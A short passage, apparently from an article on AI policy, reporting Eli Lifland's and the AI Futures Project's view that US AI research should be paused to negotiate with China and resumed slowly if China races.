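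Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown can provide enough time, however well companies manage it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". Lifland and the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race, they would have US companies resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The phases would then have no fixed length, and governments would have to keep a usable version of each safeguard ready in case time ran out.
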